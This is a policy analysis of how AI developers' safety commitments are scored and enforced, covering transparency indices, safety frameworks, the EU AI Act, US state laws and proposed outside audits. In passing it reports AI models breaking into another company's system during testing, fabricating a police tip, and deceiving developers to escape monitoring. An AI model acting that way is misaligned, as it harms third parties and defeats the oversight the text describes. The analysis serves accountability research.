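Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, and judged whether each of the 16 companies met each indicator, yes or no. They counted only material that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for every answer, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

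The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6 percent. Two people who each answered yes at random 53 percent of the time, close to the final average, would agree on about half the questions (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect, even though they read the same kind of documents. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For instance, it is hard to decide what a company must do to "advance privacy".

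The average score was 53.3 percent and the median 50 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 3 |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 |
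| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% | 4 |
| Public reporting on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 3 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 53% | 25 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights by either of the two averages the paper gives. The average is 17 percent in the abstract, which puts 11 companies at zero, and 23 percent in the detailed results. The difference is exactly what three points for Palantir would add. The detailed scores include those points, but the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero.

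The highest average, for marking AI-generated sound and images, is partly an artefact of the scoring. Eight of the 16 companies received all four points because they did not make models that produce sound or images. Excluding those 32 points lowers the overall average to 50 percent (224 of the remaining 448 points).

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had an average score of 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored well above the eight that joined in September. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments. But its six members are all large companies that build their own advanced models, whereas some later signatories mostly don't develop models and had little to report on protecting model weights.

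### OpenAI's score and the meaning of a zero

OpenAI earned 25 of 30 points, or 83.3 percent. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, has more than three times the weight of rewards for outsiders, which has two. The choice of weights can change how companies with similar scores rank. If every commitment counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85 percent and remain first, but Microsoft would overtake Google, 74 percent to 72.

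The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public document showing that a company had done what was being scored. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. OpenAI lost two points on that commitment for not reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses, and those omissions did break the commitment.

OpenAI's third zero was for a programme to detect employees who might steal model weights. It may well have had one without disclosing it, since a description could help a thief. The fourth was for giving its trust and safety teams enough staff or authority, which a company can also do without announcing it. All 16 companies scored zero on the last item, helping citizens understand AI, so the scorers may have set the standard too high.

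A "yes" can also be too generous. Every company got a point for joining a forum to share safety practices, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point on protecting children for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers credited constructive steps even if a company did something contradictory elsewhere.

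Companies' own claims were sometimes even more generous. Meta claimed to meet the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce credited itself for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims by reading the documents closely, without access to either company.

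Each of these scores describes a single date, and some companies may already have followed the practices before they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have changed because of it.

### Six developers six months after a think tank's advice

In February 2024 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published recommendations on safeguards for companies that build products on other developers' AI models. Six months later it reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, as *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* describes. None of the six had made the recommended changes, according to the think tank's press release, *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*.

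It then picked out four priorities: ways for end users to report problems, tools for filtering unsafe content, standardised transparency reports, and documentation that helps other companies comply with the rules. A review of public policies would have missed any of these that a developer offered privately to its business customers. Six months is also short for a company that has to redesign its contracts and software. Still, the result is more informative than anything available on the federal practices of October 2026, because the think tank named the companies, knew what it had asked for and checked them all at the same time. The count of zero among six developers also leaves little doubt that the advice had not been enough to change their public policies by then.

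### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced the longest series, scoring developers on 100 indicators of transparency in three editions. The indicators cover topics such as training data, a model's risks and its effects once people use it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that the average score rose by 21 points in the second edition and fell by 17 in the third.

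| Edition | Average score | Method and sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | First set of 100 indicators |
| 2024 | 58 | Same indicators; 74% of the companies contacted submitted reports on themselves |
| 2025 | 41 | New and stricter indicators; 30% of the companies contacted submitted reports; four companies scored for the first time |

The 17-point fall partly reflects the new companies. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. With 13 companies averaging 41, the nine that had also been in the previous edition must have averaged about 50:

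(13 × 41 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 ≈ 50

The new companies lowered the 2025 average by about nine points. The stricter indicators probably account for some of the rest of the drop, because a company that published the same information as before could now earn fewer points.

Scores may also have fallen because companies submitted fewer reports. The researchers had to gather information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports the year before. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by less than ten. How much a company's score drops when it stops submitting reports presumably depends on how much information it has already put on its website.

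Changes in method cannot explain everything, however. Stanford University (2025) reports, for example, that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and that Google was so late with documents on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 among the six companies that appear in all three editions, and were the bottom two by 2025.

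IBM and Writer improved significantly despite the stricter indicators. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. But Wang and colleagues gave IBM only 53 percent on the White House commitments, with no points for red-teaming or protecting model weights. A company can evidently be very open about how it builds a model while publishing little about how it tests and protects it.

### The AI Safety Index

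The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts reads the evidence on each company and grades the company from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The table shows the overall grades. The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The others come from the institute's own summaries: *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

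| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The sample grew by one company each time, so the industry's average is not comparable between editions. For the July 2026 edition, the institute also added two indicators to the existing 35, one on serious incidents and one on military use, both in the area called current harms. The additions cannot explain why xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 on the index's four-point scale, because xAI already had an F for current harms. Its governance grade fell from D to F.

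In December 2025, five companies answered the institute's questionnaire for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Five also answered in 2026 and took the top five places, above the four that did not answer: Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, but the questionnaire also gives the panel favourable evidence that it would not otherwise have. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so a few answers could easily have decided their order.

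The experts choose their own weights, and the institute publishes only their averages. DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year. The company may have improved and relapsed that quickly, but a change in the evidence or in the panel's expectations is at least as likely. Differences of a few hundredths, such as those between Anthropic's last three scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, mean nothing in an index like this.

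Mistral objected that the method did not suit its approach, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report on NDTV. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it has less control over them after release than a company that runs its models on its own computers. The objection may be fair for some indicators, but it does not justify leaving the questionnaire unanswered. The panel also criticised Mistral for lacking a full safety framework, which releasing models openly hardly excuses.

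Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved its score. The other seven scored lower, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell by less than a tenth of a point. Six of seven companies had improved between July and December 2025. The series is too short and uneven to show an industry trend.

### Twelve safety frameworks and the best of their peers

By late 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

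The researchers then combined the best scores that any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion. Suppose there were only two equally weighted criteria. If one company scored 80 and 10 percent and another scored 20 and 60, their totals would be 45 and 40 percent, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would reach 70. For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" was 54 percent, three times the median.

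This is useful evidence against the claim that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already put each of them in writing. It doesn't prove that a single company could take on all of them together. It also doesn't show that any of them work, because the researchers scored what the frameworks promise, not what the companies do. Even the combined best practices fell well short of the full standard.

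The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. A company that copied its best peers would score 75 percent there, compared with a median of 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The gap was smallest for risk analysis, where even copying the best peers would give a score of only 39 percent. This fits the researchers' suggestion that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but are still inventing ways to measure the risks of AI.

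Vague wording makes many of the frameworks hard to check. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, a commitment they could hardly break. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised its framework because it learned something or because it lowered its standards.

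### Anthropic's rewrite and other weakened commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the strongest promise of any frontier developer, which was to pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise, according to Gallagher. Gallagher writes about the findings of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies.

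Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, gave another reason: the original policy, which he had helped design, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a very costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

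Karnofsky's argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a strict rule can make measurements of a danger less honest if the people doing the measuring work for the company that would have to stop. English hospitals had a similar reason not to recheck old safety alerts. But Karnofsky's argument is equally a reason to have someone else do the measuring. Kaplan's reason, competition, also applied when Anthropic first made the promise, although competitors may have become a more serious threat since then.

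Gallagher does not mention Anthropic ever pausing under the old policy, so it is unclear whether withdrawing the promise to pause changed the company's daily work. But outsiders can no longer check Anthropic against that promise if a model crosses a threshold without the required safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies now made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

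Anthropic's grade for its safety framework in the index rose from C+ to B− between December 2025 and July 2026, despite this retreat. The panel criticised the company for giving up its pause commitment and recommended that it reverse the decision, but the grade covers four broad indicators, and the panel praised the framework's detail and its commitment to third-party audits. The grade therefore doesn't show whether a company has kept a particular promise, which has to be checked separately.

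Several other disputes are about whether companies followed frameworks that were still in force.

| Company | Promise | What happened | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to release a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a particular test | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week after publishing the rule | The rule did not apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with high hacking ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with measures that might not meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently for long periods |
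| Google | New risk tests after a material increase in performance | Updated its Deep Think mode, which more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, without publishing new tests | Tests of the earlier model applied, and it had done more tests internally |

These accounts come from Gallagher, whose organisation campaigns for stricter oversight, and the companies reject the implied accusations. The xAI case is still the easiest to judge, because the company published a number and then a result that exceeded it. In OpenAI's case, two outside commentators thought the wording was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release. Public documents neither confirm nor refute Google's claim about its internal tests.

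### Both growth and retreat

Some kinds of commitment have grown and others have faded. Developers have put more in writing. Twelve had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and the Future of Life Institute gave Meta's framework a C− in July 2026, up from D+ seven months earlier. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and its internal use of models. Some of this growth is probably not voluntary, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached.

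The retreat is clearest in the promise to pause, which is the hardest to keep because a pause could let competitors overtake the company. A company can add a chapter on manipulation without delaying a product. Publishing less is a separate kind of retreat, and the missing report on Llama 4 is better evidence of it than any average score.

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but had still not published a framework two years later. The panel told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework. xAI published its framework six months after the deadline it had set itself.

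It is much less certain whether safety practices inside the companies have become stronger or weaker, because none of these scorers observed the companies' internal work. A better measure of change in what companies disclose would at least be easy to produce, because Wang and colleagues published all 480 answers with their reasons and sources, along with the scripts they used to search for documents. Anyone could score the same 16 companies on the same 30 questions again.

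## What AI laws in Europe and US states allow regulators to check

Groups that score AI developers have no right to see what a company keeps private. Four laws give governments somewhat more access: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. All four require developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, and the European and Illinois laws also let someone outside the company examine its records. None of them requires a developer to follow a new safety advisory such as the federal practices of October 2026. But a developer that writes such a practice into its safety framework can become legally liable for abandoning it.

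### The four laws side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of the three state laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow most of its wording. All three define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

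| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Large frontier developers, with a few duties for smaller ones | As in California | As in California |
| What they publish or report | Technical documents, a summary of training content, serious incidents | Safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also ownership and contacts | As in New York, plus an audit report |
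| Review of the framework | At least yearly under the Code of Practice | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Who may inspect | European Commission | Nobody under the act | Nobody under the act | An independent auditor, every year |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
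| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |

The European penalty is far larger than California's. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3 percent is €600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is no more than 0.2 percent of any large frontier developer's yearly revenue, so such a company may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

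New York and Illinois also make it easier to decide which companies to count in an adoption rate, a question the federal agencies left open. Both states require large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves, their owners and a contact for officials, and each state will publish a list of those that have filed. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

### The European Code of Practice

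The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. A Code of Practice details how to do this. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that independent experts drafted the code, the EU published it on 10 July 2025, and companies may choose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. A company that does not sign must still meet the legal duties and show how it does so by other means.

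The code therefore has more force than an ordinary advisory. A developer may choose not to use its methods, but the Commission can then ask what the developer does instead. Nuclear plants did not have to give anyone that explanation when they chose not to follow an NRC information notice.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk inside a company. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance, which means checking that the other work is adequate. They must describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official could check this by asking for the names and budgets. The answers would be informative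 because internal auditing was a common gap in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

The Commission has less scope to ask about guidance from elsewhere. It can demand information needed to show that a provider is meeting the act's own duties. It could ask how a provider contains its agents during tests, because that is relevant to reducing risk, but it could not penalise the provider just for ignoring American guidance.

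It is also uncertain how far the act applies to unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was in internal testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Much of the October advice concerns training and testing, so this dispute affects whether the Commission could ask about those practices before a model is released.

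California's law is clearer on this point. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and its framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use. The report on each new model is the only requirement that doesn't apply until the model is released.

### What California's best-practice clause requires

SB 53 comes closest to mentioning safety advisories in the first of ten subjects that a framework must cover. The developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Under this clause, a new advisory could in principle require the developer to adopt the practice, explain why it hasn't, or mention it.

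The act requires developers to write, publish, implement and comply with their frameworks, but the clause on best practices requires them only to describe their approach, not to adopt any practices. Some summaries make it sound stricter. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that frameworks "must show alignment" with national and international standards, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists such alignment among the things they must document. Under the text itself, a developer could comply by describing how it decides which standards to use, even if it uses few.

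The act's best-practice clause also does not require developers to explain each practice they reject. Elsewhere, the act requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, and one that redacts part of a document to describe why. Under the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in what they disclose in the reports that accompany new models.

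It is doubtful that a developer even has to mention a particular advisory. The October practices are voluntary guidance from federal agencies, and they are not an industry consensus just because a NIST consortium commented on the draft. A developer could argue that they fall outside all three categories in the clause. The developer must still say something about the subject, because its framework has to cover incidents and the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use.

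Suppose three developers read the invented advisory to have a second engineer approve any change that widens a model's network access. Their frameworks all already contain the sentence "We review new guidance every year and adopt what suits our systems."

| Developer | What it adds to its framework | What the state could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| A | A promise to use second approval | Second approval, for as long as the promise stands |
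| B | Its reasons for preferring an automatic block | The automatic block, if B promises to use it |
| C | Nothing | The yearly review of guidance |

All three companies probably comply with the clause. But if engineers at A stop asking for second approval, A has broken its own framework and the attorney general can seek a penalty. C never used second approval, so it has broken nothing. The law therefore treats the company that adopted the advice and let it lapse more harshly than the one that ignored it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep specific promises out of frameworks.

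If a company has promised to require second approval, the law helps guard against lapses. Company A cannot lawfully drop the requirement by quietly deleting a sentence. If the change is material, A must publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

The yearly review does little to make developers consider new practices quickly. A developer that finished its review on 1 October 2026, two weeks before the federal practices appeared, could wait until autumn 2027 to consider them.

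New York's wording is slightly stronger, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects. Officials could object that C's single sentence isn't detailed enough, but they couldn't order C to adopt second approval. A more promising provision of the RAISE Act lets the state office in charge consider new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to ask every large developer which of the ten federal practices it follows and since when. Developers would be reporting on themselves, but one that lied about its management of catastrophic risk could face a penalty.

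### Incident reports and federal guidance

The federal agencies want developers to report near misses, but the state laws set a much higher bar. Under these laws, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident can also qualify without such harm if a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

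Most of the known test incidents of 2026 probably fall below this threshold. If a model enters another company's system and nobody is hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the laws describe. The fabricated police tip in Philadelphia looks like a control incident under the federal definition, but it does not look like a critical one under state law. A developer could therefore obey all three state laws and never report the kind of event that the October practices are meant to catch.

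The state laws can make some federal guidance binding. California's emergency services office may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, and it violates state law if it fails to meet the document's standards. New York has a similar provision.

The October practices are a poor candidate for designation, because a designated document must set reporting standards at least equivalent to the state's. The published summaries describe an invitation to share information, with no fixed deadline comparable to California's 15 days. Illinois also requires the federal document itself to mandate independent audits, which the October practices clearly do not. A later, stricter version might qualify in California or New York, but it would bind only developers that opted in. They would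 have no reason to opt in unless they found the federal rules easier to follow.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them that month. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the letters to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

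The Commission sent two sets of letters. The first asked about the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Several news reports give 30 as the number of companies asked about safety, but according to Mondaq, that figure refers to the second set. The Commission has not published how many developers it asked about safety. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

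The letters were headed "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may ignore a simple request for certain AI systems, though the Commission can fine them for a false answer. For general-purpose models, the act lets the Commission require documents. If a simple request has the same limited effect for these models, a developer could lawfully have ignored the letter, and the Commission would have needed to make a more formal demand.

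Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Its requests did not mean that it had found a breach. Mätzler's article of 2 December describes new channels for contacting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. Whistleblowers, other complainants and companies that build on the models can use them. These channels could matter more than another questionnaire, because an engineer who knows that nobody follows a written policy can contradict a provider's reassuring reply.

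If a company's replies are inadequate, the Commission can run its own evaluation of a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, and that in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As with the US government's model tests, officials would still need the company's records or staff to learn whether it had followed a procedure during training.

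In the United States, only California's law, SB 53, was in force by December 2026. It allows the state attorney general to go to court over disputes such as whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Before 2026, outsiders could only argue about such cases. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover failures to follow a framework.

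California's less formal supervision is hard for outsiders to see. Developers' incident reports and their summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency services office does not have to produce its first anonymised account of incidents until 1 January 2027. SB 53 gives no official the right to enter a company or inspect its files, so the state depends heavily on employees. The act protects employees responsible for dealing with critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. A test engineer without that responsibility might not qualify for this protection.

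### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's section on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework.

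The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies or notes.

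The audit report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what information the auditors reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials have a right only to the redacted copy. If the developer can justify redacting the details of a serious weakness, the public and the state may therefore learn about it only in outline.

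For the three invented developers, the auditor could ask A for its record of second approvals over the past year, B for evidence that its automatic block works, and C for its yearly review of new guidance. If C had never carried out a review, its general sentence would be false. The audit would verify these practices and re-verify them every year, but it would not make C adopt second approval.

The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act, although the auditor would see how the framework deals with incidents. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

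An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, but only from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow. California removed the audit requirement before passing the bill, whereas Illinois gave auditors about 18 months to prepare. If few firms have the skills to do these audits by 2028, developers may all hire the same two or three, which would then have a lot to lose by offending a client.

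California's Assembly Bill 1405 concerns a separate register of AI auditors. A register can help developers and the public identify auditors, but SB 53 does not require any developer to hire one. A listing would also not show that an auditor had examined a particular company or asked about a particular advisory.

### Enforcing rules that companies wrote themselves

Critics can fairly object that the state laws mostly enforce what companies wrote for themselves. A developer sets its own risk thresholds, chooses its own safeguards and can word its promises too vaguely for an auditor or a court to find a breach. Texas power companies completed their own winter plans before February 2021, and many of their plants still froze. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law could require the company to justify a material change, but not to keep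 the promise.

Promises that a company writes for itself are often still worth enforcing. At Davis-Besse, an auditor could have found the lapse by comparing the plant's promise to repair every leaking joint with its repair records, without any new rule about boric acid. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes the Illinois audits as a move from transparency to verification.

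The laws also limit companies' choices. A developer cannot leave out a subject such as internal use because it would rather not discuss it, and it cannot lawfully mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Companies have even less choice in Europe, because the act itself sets duties and outside experts wrote the code.

But the critics are largely right about the state laws on the adoption of new advice. A regulator could fix much of this by requiring each developer to list the relevant advisories and say whether it has adopted each one, uses an alternative or has declined, without making every advisory compulsory. An Illinois auditor could then check the list, and New York's office may already have the power to ask for one.

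### Federal attempts to override state law

The state laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

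An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one, and a court could block one that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The effect on safety advisories would depend on what replaced the state laws. A national law with audits could extend the Illinois system to every large developer in the country. If Congress removed the state duties and left only voluntary federal guidance, developer A could abandon second approval without giving a reason, and no state auditor would check.

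## Proposals and pledges for periodic outside checks on AI developers

Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators' announced assignments mostly concern how AI models behave. None includes checking whether a developer follows the federal practices of October 2026, although one evaluator at Anthropic has broad enough access to do so.

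### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for periodic outside checks on AI developers. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. An auditor could therefore ask about a safety advisory that the developer had never promised to follow.

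The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harm that develops as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. It mainly concerns developers that keep their model weights private, and only part of it suits companies such as Mistral that release theirs.

The auditors would assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. For example, a developer might have strong safeguards on its public product while its own engineers use a version with fewer limits. Auditors would look at models and the software around them, computing hardware, and governance. They would check hardware because unaccounted-for computing power might have gone into an undisclosed training run.

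### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, from the lowest, where auditors take most of what the company says on trust, to the highest, where they could detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, selected documents, key staff | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
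| 2 | Months | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, any process, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | As level 3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

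The authors recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

At level 1, auditors mainly read documents and talk to key staff, which is not enough to establish whether a developer has adopted an advisory. The NRC's auditors did much the same in 1990, when they rated the corrosion programme at Davis-Besse satisfactory. At level 2, auditors can compare written policy with actual decisions, but only in the areas they sample.

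### How long a finding stays valid

An audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If any of these conditions changed materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower status until someone reviewed it.

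Under one proposal, outside reviewers would check things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor settings that can change overnight.

A finding on the invented advisory about second approval might read: "In March, this team's software blocked any change to network access without a second engineer's approval." The finding would lapse when the team replaced the software. Someone would still have to decide which smaller changes matter, and the authors acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold.

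### Who would pay and who would choose

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside assessments, and the companies choose the assessors. Brundage and colleagues consider this a danger, because an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these, because they found little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

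They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms not to depend on any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. Staying below that level would be hard in such a small industry. A firm that audited only five developers for equal fees would get 20 percent of its income from each.

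### Narrower reviews and an industry body

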